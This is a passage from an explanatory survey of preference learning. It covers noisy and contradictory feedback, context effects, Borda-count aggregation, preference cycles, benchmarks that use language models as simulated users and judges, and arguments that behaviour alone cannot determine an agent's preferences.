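With 40% of answers wrong, margin noise and the hybrid stopped the cheetah from learning anything. But similarity and magnitude noise harmed the walker less than uniform noise at the same rate. Li and colleagues suggest that confusing similar clips does less harm to the network because their rewards are usually similar, and that RIME can detect magnitude noise more easily because the errors share a conspicuous feature.

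The robot earned less reward than it did under uniform noise in 65 of 96 comparisons, which covered three robots, four error rates and eight types of noise. Each figure averages only five runs, and the runs varied widely. For example, the four-legged robot earned an average reward of 575 under 10% uniform noise, with a standard deviation of 270. Many of the individual differences could therefore be due to chance.

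One of the eight noise types suggests that the harm errors do depends on more than whether RIME's check misses them. Li and colleagues designed it to reverse the answers whose reversal would conflict least with the network's predictions. It did less damage to the walker than uniform noise at all four error rates, though it was generally more harmful elsewhere.

RIME often did no better than algorithms that make no attempt to remove errors. When the researchers compared it with PEBBLE and two other algorithms, RIME was not the best in 94% of the cheetah's cases, 63% of the walker's and 56% of the four-legged robot's. In a test with similarity noise on the walker, they gave RIME the error rate and let it ignore the most similar pairs. This version consistently beat ordinary RIME. As with flawed planners, a correct description of the flaw helped, but the experimenter had to supply it.

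Li and colleagues also used a vision-language model, a program that interprets images and text, as the teacher to compare pictures of a cart balancing a pole. The smallest version was wrong on 46% of pairs, which is close to guessing. Training on its answers still worked much better than training with uniform noise at the same error rate, with average returns of −201 versus −2,237. Most of the model's errors were on pairs of pictures with similar pole angles. The share of wrong answers is therefore a poor guide to how much those errors will impair learning.

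### Context that the algorithm can't see

An agent can contradict itself without making any mistakes. It may prefer A to B in one mood and B to A in another, while the algorithm receives only the answers. The same problem arises when an experimenter pools answers from agents with different preferences. In both cases, the answers depend on context that the algorithm does not receive.

Siththaranjan and colleagues (2024) showed in *Distributional Preference Learning* that standard preference learning ranks options from inconsistent comparisons by Borda count, which is, in effect, each option's average win rate against the others. This result holds when the algorithm fits one utility function with the Bradley-Terry model and has unlimited answers spread evenly over all pairs.

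Suppose 60% of answers come from context 1 and 40% from context 2, and the agent always names the option with the higher utility in its current context.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility in context 1 (60%) | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Utility in context 2 (40%) | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| **Average utility** | 6 | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| Win rates against the other two | 60% and 60% | 40% against A, 100% against C | 40% against A, 0% against B |
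| **Borda count** | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

The Borda count puts B first, but average utility puts A first by a wide margin. In the Borda count, A's win over B by 9 in context 1 counts the same as one of B's wins over C by 1.

The fitted function contradicts the direct comparisons between A and B. The best-fitting Bradley-Terry utilities are about 0.31 for B, 0 for A and −1.24 for C, which imply that the agent will choose B over A 58% of the time, when it actually does so 40% of the time. An experimenter would have to check this pair separately to notice the discrepancy, because the ranking alone doesn't show it.

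The ranking also depends on how many answers come from each context. Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, prove that the algorithm returns one context's ranking in full if that context supplies more than a share

$$\frac{K-1}{K+m}$$

of the answers. Here K is the number of options. To find m, take each pair that the contexts rank differently, count the options that lie between the two in the context's own ranking, and use the smallest count. In the example K is 3, and m is 0 because nothing lies between A and B in context 1, so the threshold is two-thirds. If context 1 supplied 70% of the answers instead of 60%, the Borda counts would be 0.70 for A, 0.65 for B and 0.15 for C. The algorithm would return A, B, C, and context 2 would have no effect on the order.

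The learned reward still preserves preferences that hold in every context. In both contexts, B beats C and everything that C beats, so B must have the higher Borda count. Lin and Brown use this result to study users who have different goals but all want to avoid danger. If the penalty for an unsafe step is large enough to outweigh everything else in a clip, all the users prefer any safe clip to any unsafe one, and the learned reward also ranks every safe clip above every unsafe one.

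One test used an agent that had to stay out of restricted areas. Most users wanted it to stand still, a minority wanted it to move fast, and the majority supplied ten times as much data. The learned reward correctly scored safe clips above unsafe ones, but it also overrated standing still. Adding this reward to a new task would therefore carry over the majority's goal as well as the safety rule.

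It is less clear that A is the right answer in the three-option example. If context 1 gave A a utility of 1.1 instead of 10, the agent would give the same answers, but A's average utility would be 0.66 and B would come first. No algorithm could tell the two agents apart using these answers. The average is also meaningful only if the utilities in the two contexts share a scale, and philosophical accounts of context effects differ on whether an algorithm should try to recover an average at all.

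Siththaranjan and colleagues propose learning a distribution of utilities for each option instead of a single number. One version estimates a mean and a variance, and another estimates the probability of each of several utility levels. In the example, A should have a wide distribution, because it comes first in one context and last in the other. B never comes last, so its distribution should be narrower.

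A wide distribution is a sign that something outside the data may be changing the answers. A program could then act cautiously, for example by ranking options by their utility in the worst tenth of cases, which would favour B. But the program can't determine from the distributions whether A is worth 10 or 1.1 in context 1, because the answers don't contain that information. It also can't determine from them which context the agent is in today.

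### Context that the algorithm can see

If the algorithm can observe the context, it can learn how the context changes the agent's choices. Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025), in *Context Matters*, study a robot arm in a kitchen. Its user wants it to keep away from a hot stove but doesn't care how close it gets to a cold one. They argue that the user's preference for safety is the same in both cases, and that the heat changes only how much the distance from the stove matters.

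For example, let d be the distance from the stove and h its heat, both between 0 and 1. The robot could adjust the distance to 1 − h(1 − d), which is 1 when the stove is cold and d when it is fully hot. Suppose the user's reward is this adjusted distance plus a score for speed.

| Route | Distance d | Speed | Reward, stove cold | Reward, stove hot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over the stove | 0.2 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
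| Around the stove | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.4 |

The user prefers the first route when the stove is cold and the second when it is hot, even though the reward function is the same in both cases. An algorithm that couldn't observe the stove's temperature would receive contradictory answers.

The algorithm of Forsey-Smerek and colleagues learns the adjustments and the weights separately. It first asks about one feature at a time, such as which of two situations better respects the distance from the stove. If the stove is off in both, the user should report a tie. It then asks which situations the user prefers overall, and learns the weight of each adjusted feature.

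The researchers tested it in three simulated environments, where the arm carried a block, a cup or a sharp utensil. The context was the stove's heat and either the block's weight, the cup's fullness or the utensil's sharpness. Simulated users answered by Boltzmann choice, using reward functions the researchers had written. The researchers measured how often the learned reward ranked pairs of new situations correctly, averaged over ten reward functions. A competing method learned from up to 50 other reward functions and had to learn the effects of context from general preference questions.

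The new method needed about a tenth as many preference questions to reach the same accuracy. With only five to ten questions, it did up to 15% better. But the simulated users matched the algorithm's assumption that rewards are weighted sums of context-adjusted features. A user who cared less about safety itself on some days would not fit this assumption, because the weights would change too. In the experiment where context affected only one feature, the algorithm was also given the identity of that feature.

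### Cycles

The stamp collector's answers form a cycle even when the context is fixed and she makes no mistakes. The utility function that best fits them captures none of her three preferences. In a longer ranking, what is lost depends on where the cycle is.

Suppose an agent with five stamps prefers T to all the others, prefers every other stamp to Z, and has a cycle among A, B and C. If the algorithm queries each pair equally often, the fitted ranking orders the stamps by number of wins. T has four wins, Z has none, and A, B and C have two each, so the ranking puts T first, Z last and the other three tied in between. It is right about seven of the ten pairs and wrongly implies indifference about the other three. If the agent had 100 stamps and only one such cycle, the ranking would be wrong about just 3 of 4,950 pairs.

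A cycle does more damage when it connects options that are far apart in the ranking. Suppose the agent ranks five stamps in the order A, B, C, D, E, except that it prefers E to A. A and B then have three wins each, C has two, and D and E have one each. Ranking the stamps by wins ties A with B and D with E, and still wrongly places A above E.

An algorithm may also miss a cycle because of which comparisons it requests. If preferences are transitive, it can sort K options with roughly K log₂ K comparisons, or about 660 for 100 options, and deduce the rest. But if the agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, an algorithm that has observed the first two preferences will deduce that the agent prefers A to C and never test that pair. It will then return a consistent ranking even though the agent's preferences are cyclic.

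A utility function may also be the wrong thing to look for. Suppose one experimenter gives an agent utilities for three stamps and a faulty comparison rule that produces a cycle, while another writes the cycle directly into a second agent's preferences. The two agents could give identical answers, but only the first has a true ranking that the algorithm should try to recover. A program that treated the second agent as indifferent would be wrong about every pair, and would predict that the agent wouldn't pay ten cents for a swap.

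Nishimura (2018), in *The transitive core*, considers agents of the first kind, whose cycles come from mistakes, and asks which of their apparent preferences an observer should trust. The proposed rule accepts that X is at least as good as Y only if two conditions hold for every option W. If the agent likes W at least as much as X, it must also like W at least as much as Y, and if it likes Y at least as much as W, it must also like X at least as much as W. Nishimura shows that this is the only rule with a certain set of sensible properties. For the agent with one cycle in the middle of its ranking, the rule puts T first and Z last and leaves A, B and C unranked against each other. It doesn't infer that the agent is indifferent among those three, but it can't recover any true ranking they may have.

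An algorithm can represent cycles by estimating a separate probability for every pair. The drawback is that it needs more data, as Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026), in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, show with a simple example. There are K options and n answers about each of the M = K(K − 1)/2 pairs. The agent really does have a utility function, and the probability that it picks one option over another is ½ plus the difference in their utilities. With probability at least 1 − δ, the largest error in any estimated probability is at most

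$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2M/\delta)}{2n}} \quad \text{for separate pairs,} \qquad \sqrt{\frac{2(K-1)\ln(2K/\delta)}{nK^2}} \quad \text{for a utility function.}$$

The first limit is larger by a factor that grows roughly as √K. An algorithm that fits a utility function can use all K − 1 comparisons involving an option to estimate its utility, whereas the other algorithm learns about each pair only from the answers about that pair.

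With 100 options, 100 answers per pair and δ = 0.05, the upper limit on the error is about 0.25 for the algorithm that treats pairs separately and 0.04 for the one that fits a utility function. The first algorithm would need about 37 times as many answers to reach the same limit as the second. The actual errors could differ by less than these limits do. A model that allowed only certain kinds of cycle might also need fewer answers than one that treats every pair separately.

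Formenti and colleagues chose an agent without cycles so that both methods could in principle be right. For the stamp collector, the result is reversed. She always gives the same answer about each pair, so one answer per pair is enough to learn all three preferences, but no utility function can represent them, however many answers are collected.

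## Can language models infer the preferences of simulated users?

The algorithms described so far learn from an agent's movements or from its choices between two options. A language model can also ask users what they want and learn from their replies. To test this ability, researchers now commonly have one language model play the user. They write a profile of the user's preferences and show it only to that model. Another model, the assistant, questions or helps the user, and the researchers check its output against the profile.

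The profile is the ground truth, as the utility gap of 1 was for the tea drinker. The tea drinker's choices followed a formula, but here the experimenter can only instruct a language model to behave as though it had the preferences in the profile. If the model doesn't do so, the assistant's score will be misleading.

### Building one user

In *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making*, Hyk and Saisubramanian (2026) tested assistants for household robots. They built a simulated user for their kitchen test.

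1. They started with a published set of 900 requests to a kitchen robot and selected the 373 whose right answer depends on the user's preferences. A request for a plate, for example, may leave open whether to bring the ceramic one or the plastic one.
2. People had already labelled the best action for each request, but they disagreed with each other. The researchers replaced them with one imaginary person who follows 57 rules. Of these, 37 depend on the options (given ceramic and plastic, the person wants ceramic) and 20 on the request (if it mentions pasta, the person wants lasagna).
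3. A program applied the rules in a fixed order to find the correct action for each request. Rules about cookware come before the rule about materials, so that a liking for ceramic can't override a liking for the frying pan.
4. Claude Opus 4.6 received a description of the preferences and instructions to pretend to be a person who had these preferences and no others. It had to answer only what the assistant asked, in a sentence or two, and express no strong preference about anything the profile left out.
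5. The assistant saw ten example requests without the correct actions. It asked the user up to ten questions and condensed the replies into a numbered list of rules, such as always serving drinks cold.
6. The assistant used its rules to choose among the listed actions for new requests, and a program counted how often it chose the correct one.

### Asking the right questions

The table shows the results of this test and two similar ones, published in May 2026. The figures are the percentage of correct choices, averaged over assistants built on Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-nano.

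| Test | No information about the user | Transcript of a conversation | Rules drawn from a conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen requests | 50.3 | 64.0 | 83.3 |
| Putting objects away | 28.0 | 33.8 | 47.8 |
| Fetching food and drink | 30.8 | 60.3 | 67.1 |

Hyk and Saisubramanian credit the improvement in the last column to turning the conversation into explicit rules. But their method also learned whether its earlier decisions had been right and could ask the user another question, which probably accounts for some of the improvement. The scores for putting objects away are low partly because each object has eight possible places and the assistant gets credit only for choosing this user's favourite, even when the original human labellers found other places acceptable.

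The researchers also tested a user who misleads the assistant. Playing this user, Claude Opus 4.6 answered the follow-up questions with the opposite of what the profile said, changed its answers from turn to turn and was sometimes vague. The method adopts new rules only if they would have matched or beaten the old ones on recent decisions, and it rejected 25 of the 33 proposed revisions. This defence works because the user misled the assistant only in conversation, while the verdicts on past decisions came from the correct answers. If the user had lied about those too, the method would have had nothing reliable to check the new rules against.

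Free-form answers need a different kind of scoring. In *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?*, Tsaknakis, Song and colleagues (2025) gave each simulated user, played by GPT-4o, a question and one to three preferences, such as avoiding spicy food. The assistant could ask the user one question per turn for up to ten turns. After each reply, it wrote a full answer to the user's original question, and GPT-4o, acting as a judge, decided whether it satisfied every preference. The conversation ended as a success once an answer passed.

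The next table shows success rates in October 2025 for users with three preferences. All four assistants were small models, so the figures don't show what the strongest models of the time could do.

| Topic | GPT-4o-mini | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical care | 93 | 90 | 87 | 93 |
| Personal finance | 87 | 83 | 70 | 83 |
| Pet ownership | 70 | 73 | 67 | 67 |
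| Restaurants when travelling | 40 | 67 | 20 | 30 |
| Shopping | 27 | 50 | 17 | 33 |

Scores depended more on the topic than on the assistant. But a high score doesn't necessarily mean the assistant worked out the user's preferences. Mistral-7B's successful conversations about medical care averaged fewer than two questions, although each user had three preferences. Some replies may have revealed several preferences at once. Ordinary careful medical advice may also satisfy most medical preferences, or the judge may have been lenient.

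A low score is also ambiguous, because the assistant may have had trouble either inferring a preference or using it. When Tsaknakis and colleagues classified the errors, the most frequent ones occurred after the assistant had discovered a preference, which it then neglected, contradicted or applied only partly.

The benchmark's second task was to summarise a text to the user's taste. In one version, the user could comment on a draft instead of just answering the question. This raised GPT-4o-mini's success rate from 64% to 100% when the texts were patent documents and the user had three preferences, so its main difficulty in the ordinary version was getting the user to state the preferences.

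In the third task, twenty questions, the assistant has to identify a hidden object rather than a user's preferences. Claude 3.5 Haiku identified 90% of the fruits when it was told the object was a fruit, but only 7% when it wasn't. An assistant may similarly struggle to infer preferences without any indication of which kind to ask about.

### Finding preferences in old conversations

People also mention preferences in passing, long before an assistant needs to know them. *Towards Natural Personalization* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether assistants can use such remarks later. GPT-4.1 wrote 100 user profiles, each with a biography and ten preferences, and then wrote past conversations in which the preferences come up. The tested model reads this prewritten history and answers a new question.

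Each preference appears in four versions, from explicit to implicit. For example, a user who dislikes boats might say so directly in the first version and mention it during a conversation about something else in the second. In the third, the user only implies it, perhaps by asking who would spend three hours on a ferry by choice. In the fourth, the evidence is spread over several conversations. The user happily plans a sailing trip, later describes being seasick, and later still asks for a route that avoids the crossing. The researchers also insert unrelated conversations, so the history ranges from about 2,000 to 247,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word).

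In tests of seven models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, performance fell significantly as the history grew longer and the preferences became more implicit.

Multiple-choice questions were a poor measure of whether models had inferred a user's preferences. If the user dislikes boats, for example, all three wrong answers involve boats, so a model can pick the odd one out without reading the history. Most scores were far above the 25% expected from guessing. When Guo and colleagues showed the models one option at a time and asked whether it was suitable, scores were typically lower and closer to the 50% expected from guessing.

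Each user also has three preferences that never appear in the history but supposedly follow from the others. For example, somebody who buys cruelty-free, eco-friendly cosmetics may also want eco-friendly cleaning products. Inferring these preferences requires extrapolation, and the models did worse at it. But GPT-4.1 generated the answers that count as correct, and they may not match what real people want. A real person could buy eco-friendly cosmetics and still choose cleaning products by price.

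### Preferences the user has yet to form

The simulated users described so far can answer any question about their preferences. But someone buying her first hiking boots may never have heard of lug depth, the depth of the tread, so she can't say what depth she wants. *Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, June 2026) presents a shopping test whose users start out aware of only a few of their preferences, and the assistant has to help them form the rest.

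The researchers borrow a classification of product features from economics:

- The user can state a preference about a **search feature**, such as price, as soon as the assistant asks.
- An **experience feature** requires examples, because the user recognises what she likes only when she sees it.
- A **credence feature** requires an explanation. Few shoppers can choose between viscose and lyocell until someone tells them the difference.

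Each simulated user corresponds to a real customer in a dataset of clothes, films or books. The target is the last item that the customer bought or rated highly, and its features define the user's preferences. The customer's history determines how each feature is classified. If half of a customer's purchases are wool but only a tenth of the catalogue is, the method assumes that she already knows she likes wool and treats it as a search feature. A feature she chooses about as often as it occurs in the catalogue becomes an experience feature, and one that she chooses less often, or that is rare, becomes a credence feature.

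The assistant has five turns to talk to the user, then searches the catalogue and recommends five items. The user picks one, using only the preferences she has formed by then. The pair succeeds if she picks the target, so an assistant can find the target and still fail because the user doesn't recognise it. The table shows success rates in June 2026.

| Assistant | Clothes | Films | Books |
|---|---|---|---|
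| GPT-5.2 | 56 | 21 | 6 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 42 | 46 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37 | 35 | 11 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 33 | 15 | 1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 26 | 23 | 8 |

Searching was not the main obstacle for the stronger models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 94.3% when it received all the preferences at the start, compared with 27.6% when it had to learn them from the user. GPT-5.2 averaged 57.0% when every feature was a search feature and 27.7% when some required examples or explanations. All five assistants asked questions and showed examples, but none volunteered explanations of technical features, so the users never formed preferences about the credence features. A fifth of GPT-5.2's questions only confirmed things that the user had already said.

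These scores depend on both the models and how the researchers set up the assistants. When they replaced the assistants' descriptions of example items with complete lists of features, GPT-4.1-mini's average rose from 36% to 46%.

Saracay and colleagues tested their account of users with 25 people who imagined shopping for a sweater. The researchers asked about ten features, and participants could answer or request examples or an explanation. All 25 requested help with at least one feature. They then stated a preference in 85% of cases after seeing examples and 75% after reading an explanation. This supports the claim that questions alone aren't enough. It is weaker evidence that people formed preferences, because the study counted any non-empty answer as a preference, and some people may have written something just to move on.

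The simulated users are simpler than this, because one example or explanation is always enough for them to form a preference, and the preference never changes afterward. The test also assumes that the correct preference exists before the user is aware of it, which conflicts with some accounts of preference. It treats every recorded feature of the target as something the user wants. When the target is a film, the user has about 88 preferences on average, which can include one for the production company.

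### Users defined by numbers

A prose profile rarely specifies how strong a preference is. Suppose a profile describes a user who loves emotionally rich films and isn't keen on action. Film C scores 0.9 for emotional depth and 0.8 for action, and film D scores 0.4 and 0.1. If the user's utility is 2 × depth − 1 × action, C is worth 1.0 and D 0.7. If it is 2 × depth − 2 × action, C is worth 0.2 and D 0.6. The profile fits both utility functions, but a user with the first would prefer C and a user with the second would prefer D.

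Experimenters can avoid this by setting the weights directly. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) uses a choice model of this form. A language model first suggests about ten dimensions that could matter for a type of choice, such as emotional depth and humour for films. The algorithm then infers a person's weights on those dimensions from a series of choices between two options, assuming Boltzmann choice. It can also express its inferences in words, such as "You love emotional depth", so that the person can correct them.

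Wojtowicz and colleagues ran this experiment with about 900 people and with simulated participants. In both cases, the suggested dimensions led to better predictions than the same number of random ones, and the corrections helped most when the algorithm had seen few choices. But if an experimenter gives simulated participants weights on the same dimensions that the algorithm uses, the experimenter can't learn from the test whether those are the right dimensions.

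Numbers can also describe a user who doesn't always want the same thing. Gan, Tang and Liu (2026) simulated 50 users in *Statistical Priors for Implicit Preferences*. Each user made 500 requests, such as a request to order a coffee, and six services could carry out each kind of request. Some users always wanted the same service, while others had a probability of wanting each one. The assistant usually had to choose a service without being told which one the user wanted, and learned only whether its choice had been right.

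When users had a fixed favourite, a simple statistical algorithm that balanced trying new services against repeating successful ones identified the favourite 99.9% of the time. Qwen3-30B-Instruct, a language model given a complete log of its past attempts and successes, did so 70.9% of the time. Each received feedback only on the services it had chosen, so they learned from different data, and the language model may have experimented too little. But the statistical algorithm couldn't understand a user who asked for a particular service by name. The most accurate combination let the algorithm choose by default and used the language model only to detect such requests.

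For users with varying tastes, the researchers also measured how well the estimated order of the services matched the true order. The correlation was 0.54 for the statistical algorithm and 0.27 for the language model with the log. This correlation is a fairer measure than the share of correct choices, because even an assistant that knows a user's probabilities exactly will make some wrong choices. If a user wants one coffee service 60% of the time, that assistant will still be wrong on 40% of the requests that don't name a service.

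Plunkett and co-authors (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, departed from the usual design by putting the known preferences into the language model itself. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose between options such as flats, loans and holidays using randomly generated weights for each attribute, such as a flat's natural light or quietness. They then asked the models how heavily they weighed each attribute. The models' reports were somewhat accurate, although the training had shown them only choices. Further training in reporting made their reports more accurate, even about other kinds of decisions.

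A model that plays a user from a written profile can answer a question about its preferences by repeating the text. This design avoids this problem because the models had no text to repeat, but the experimenter has to check that the training worked. If a model has learned weights slightly different from the intended ones, an accurate report will look like an error unless the experimenter also estimates the weights from the model's choices.

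### Faults of simulated users

The written profiles are simpler than most people's preferences. In the test of putting objects away, Hyk and Saisubramanian counted where human labellers would accept each kind of object and made the most common place the simulated user's preference. The resulting user may not resemble any of the labellers. For example, if three people each disagree with the majority about a different one of three objects, the majority's choices match none of them. Hyk and Saisubramanian acknowledge that they test whether a method can recover a known profile, not whether the profile is realistic. Their method was less accurate when 30 people replaced the simulated user on a related kitchen test.

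In the test of fetching food and drink, the user prefers Pepsi to Sprite when asking for a soda, but Sprite to Pepsi when asking for a sweet drink. Whoever wrote the user's profile may have meant the preference to depend on context or may have made a mistake, but the scoring treats both rankings as true either way. An assistant that learned a single ranking of drinks would get some of these requests wrong.

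Simulated users also reveal preferences they weren't asked about. In one of Tsaknakis and colleagues' sample conversations, the user wanted a summary of an article about an injured dog, and its profile called for a focus on the medical details. The assistant asked whether to concentrate on the dog's survival or on the resilience of animals in general. The user was supposed to answer only what the assistant asked, but it chose neither option and requested the medical details in almost the same words as the profile, so the assistant learned the preference without having asked a good question.

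Simulated users can also make the opposite mistake and invent preferences. One user's profile contained a single preference, avoiding spicy food. The user told one assistant that it especially liked Indian, Italian and Chinese food, another that it wanted to explore the cuisine of Maharashtra, and a third that it would like butter chicken, biryani and paneer tikka. The second assistant, Qwen2.5-7B, asked about dishes from Maharashtra and then about festivals in Mumbai, and did not discover the dislike of spicy food until its fifth question. Tsaknakis and colleagues blame the assistant's narrow questions, but the user's invented preferences encouraged some of them. The judge checked answers only against the profile, so an answer could pass even if it ignored most of what the user had said.

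Hyk and Saisubramanian instruct the model not to invent preferences, but it may not comply. Saracay and colleagues have a stronger safeguard against leaks. At each turn, they give the model playing the user only the preferences that the user has formed so far, so it has no others to reveal. But this method requires a model to work out which features the assistant has just asked about or explained, and that model interpreted questions correctly only 74% of the time. If it misses a question about necklines, the user may remain unaware of their neckline preference even though the assistant asked about it.

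Judges make mistakes as well. Tsaknakis and colleagues had three Claude models check whether the judge had followed its instructions, and by majority vote GPT-4o had done so in 74% of conversations. When they tried other models as the judge, the figure was 41% for GPT-4o-mini and 11% for Mistral-7B. Even GPT-4o isn't reliable enough to support conclusions about small differences between assistants. Lenient errors accumulate because a conversation stops at the first answer the judge passes. If a judge wrongly passes 5% of bad answers, and its errors are independent, an assistant that never gives a good answer will still be counted as successful in 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, of ten-turn conversations.

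Related models may also share habits of expression or assumptions about what people want, which could make it easier for an assistant to understand a user from its own family or satisfy a judge from it. In Tsaknakis and colleagues' test, GPT-4o played the user and the judge while GPT-4o-mini was one of the assistants. Guo and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge and tested no Claude models, but GPT-4.1 wrote the histories that GPT-5 had to interpret. In the shopping test, gpt-oss-120b played the user, interpreted the assistants' messages and was also one of the five assistants. It did worse than GPT-4.1-mini with all three kinds of product, so any advantage it had did not make it the best assistant. Researchers could measure such an advantage by keeping the profiles and assistants the same and having a model from a different family play the user.

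## Can behaviour alone settle what an agent prefers?

Every algorithm described so far assumes something about how an agent's preferences produce its behaviour, even if only that the agent is close to optimal. In the replies to Wei Dai's 2009 post, people disagreed about whether an observer could find an agent's preferences without adding assumptions. Mitchell Porter argued that preferences are always something an observer imputes to a physical system. Dai thought an algorithm could search through flawed implementations of utility functions for one that matches the agent. Vladimir Nesov held that an agent's preferences depend on its internal workings, in which case two agents could behave identically and still have different preferences.

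In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) examined a search much like the one Dai had in mind. They proved that the search has far too many solutions and argued that choosing the simplest doesn't help.

### Many pairs, one behaviour

One account models behaviour as coming from a planner and a reward function. If the observer already knows what the agent would do in every possible situation, more observation can't help. The remaining task is to work out which combination of planner and reward function produced the behaviour.

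The tax agent files on day 3 because it counts all later costs at half their value. At least five pairs produce this behaviour.

| Planner | Reward | Best day to file under that reward |
|---|---|---|
| Halves later costs (the true planner) | −3, −4 or −5 for filing on day 1, 2 or 3 | Day 1 |
| Reverses the sign of every reward, then does the same calculation | 3, 4 or 5 for filing on day 1, 2 or 3 | Day 3 |
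| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the agent actually does, 0 for anything else | Day 3 |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the agent actually does, 0 for anything else | Day 1 |
| Waits twice and then files, whatever the reward | 0 for everything | Any day |

The last three pairs are the standard ones in Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, and an observer can construct them for any agent. In the third row, the agent is perfectly rational and likes doing what it does. In the fourth, it acts against its preferences and hates everything it does. Advice based on this reading happens to be good for a procrastinator. In the fifth, its behaviour has nothing to do with reward.

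Since the planner in the fifth row ignores its reward, any numbers could replace the zeros. Every reward function is therefore compatible with every behaviour. A program designed to help the agent couldn't avoid this problem by acting cautiously, either. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem by Everitt and colleagues which implies that, whatever the program does, there is some reward function under which it falls short of the best possible total by at least half the worst possible shortfall.

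### Does the simplest pair win?

When several explanations fit the data equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue against relying on simplicity here. They measure a pair's complexity by the length of the shortest program that describes it.

1. A short program can turn any pair into the behaviour, by applying the planner to the reward. So no pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself.
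2. A short program can turn the behaviour into any of the three standard pairs. So none of these is much more complex than the behaviour, and all three are close to the simplest pair possible.
3. A short program can reverse the signs in any pair. So the true pair and its reversal, like the first two rows of the table, are about equally complex.
4. A pair that matches human judgements about what people want and where they go wrong is much more complex than the behaviour.

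Suppose the shortest description of a person's behaviour takes a million bits, and each conversion adds at most 100. Every compatible pair then takes at least 999,900 bits, and each of the three standard pairs takes at most 1,000,100. If the pair that matches human judgement takes 1,050,000 bits, a method that favours simpler pairs will reject it.

The first three steps hold for any programming language in which the conversions are short. The argument would fail in a language invented to give the true pair a one-character name. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages as unreasonable, though they acknowledge that nobody has settled what a reasonable language is.

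They argue for the fourth step but don't prove it. One of their examples is anchoring, a bias in which an irrelevant number affects how much people will pay for something. In one experiment the number came from each person's social security number, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full description of the planner would have to specify the size of this bias, and of every other bias, for each product and person. It would also have to include answers to questions on which human judges differ, and we couldn't determine whose judgement to use even if we knew everything a person would do. For example, Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and people disagree about which choices between gambles are rational, sometimes changing their minds after hearing an argument.

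The conclusion depends heavily on the fourth step. A standard simplicity rule halves an explanation's prior probability for each extra bit. In the example above, the first two steps allow the true pair to be 200 bits shorter than the standard ones, which would make it 2²⁰⁰ times as probable, and only the fourth step rules this out.

The fourth step is also the one most likely to fail for a test agent. An experimenter usually writes a short planner and a short reward function, and even a very long table of behaviour is the output of that short program. The true pair of planner and reward function may therefore be about as simple as any other, so a search for the simplest pair could succeed on test agents and fail on people. Even for a test agent, though, simplicity does not reliably distinguish the true pair from its reversal.

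Other measures of simplicity don't obviously help. Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't solve the problem. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude the three standard pairs, but it would still allow a mixture in which the agent ignores reward in half of all situations and, in the other half, likes whatever it does.

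### The chocolate auction

*Toy model of preference, bias, and extra information* (Armstrong, 2021) gives an example with less strange competing explanations. A person bids for chocolate in an auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, so the best strategy is to bid what the chocolate is worth to them. The auctioneer mentions a random number, high or low, then announces either milk chocolate, described as "sweet", or dark chocolate, described as "sour".

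Suppose, using made-up prices, that a person bids £9 for milk chocolate after hearing a high number and £7 after hearing a low one, and that their bids for dark chocolate are £5 and £3. The obvious explanation is that milk is worth £8 to them and dark £4, and that anchoring moves each bid by £1. But perhaps the person enjoys naming a price close to a number they have just heard, and that enjoyment is worth £1 to them, in which case there is no bias.

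The person could also have the opposite taste, valuing dark at £8 and milk at £4, while the word "sweet" raises their bid by £4 and "sour" lowers it by £4. The words might distort the person's judgement, or they might change how much the person enjoys the chocolate. This gives six explanations that all predict the same four bids.

| Preferred chocolate | Effect of the words | Effect of the number |
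|---|---|---|
| Milk | None | Bias |
| Milk | None | Enjoyment |
| Dark | Bias | Bias |
| Dark | Bias | Enjoyment |
| Dark | Enjoyment | Bias |
| Dark | Enjoyment | Enjoyment |

A friend buying this person a chocolate bar in a plain wrapper should choose milk in the first two cases and dark in the other four. If the wrappers have the auctioneer's words on them, the friend should also choose milk in the last two cases.

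More experiments seem like the natural remedy. The auctioneer could call the dark chocolate "full-bodied" instead of "sour", or let the bidder choose the number. Someone who enjoys naming a price close to that number would ask for a low one, so they could enjoy doing this and still bid low. Someone who knows about their anchoring bias would ask for the number they were going to bid anyway, to cancel its effect.

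Armstrong objects that these experiments work only with assumptions about people, for instance that they want money and that "full-bodied" sounds better than "sour". Without such assumptions, an observer can still claim that the bidder enjoys nearby numbers by adding a second taste, for choosing one's own valuation when asked to pick a number. Armstrong thinks this second taste looks contrived to human readers only because they already know roughly how people work, and that an algorithm has to get this knowledge from somewhere other than the bids.

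### How accurate must an assumption be?

One response is to add an assumption about the planner or the reward that observation alone can't provide, which Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption. An example is near-optimal planning, which Shah and colleagues assumed in some of their tests. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share some normative assumptions, since people routinely judge each other's wants and mistakes and often agree.

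Any such assumption will be somewhat wrong about people, so it matters how much error an algorithm can tolerate. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how much for the most common choice models. They consider an algorithm with unlimited data that finds a reward function under which its assumed model reproduces the agent's behaviour exactly. They ask when this function must agree with the true one, either about which policies are best or about the ranking of all policies.

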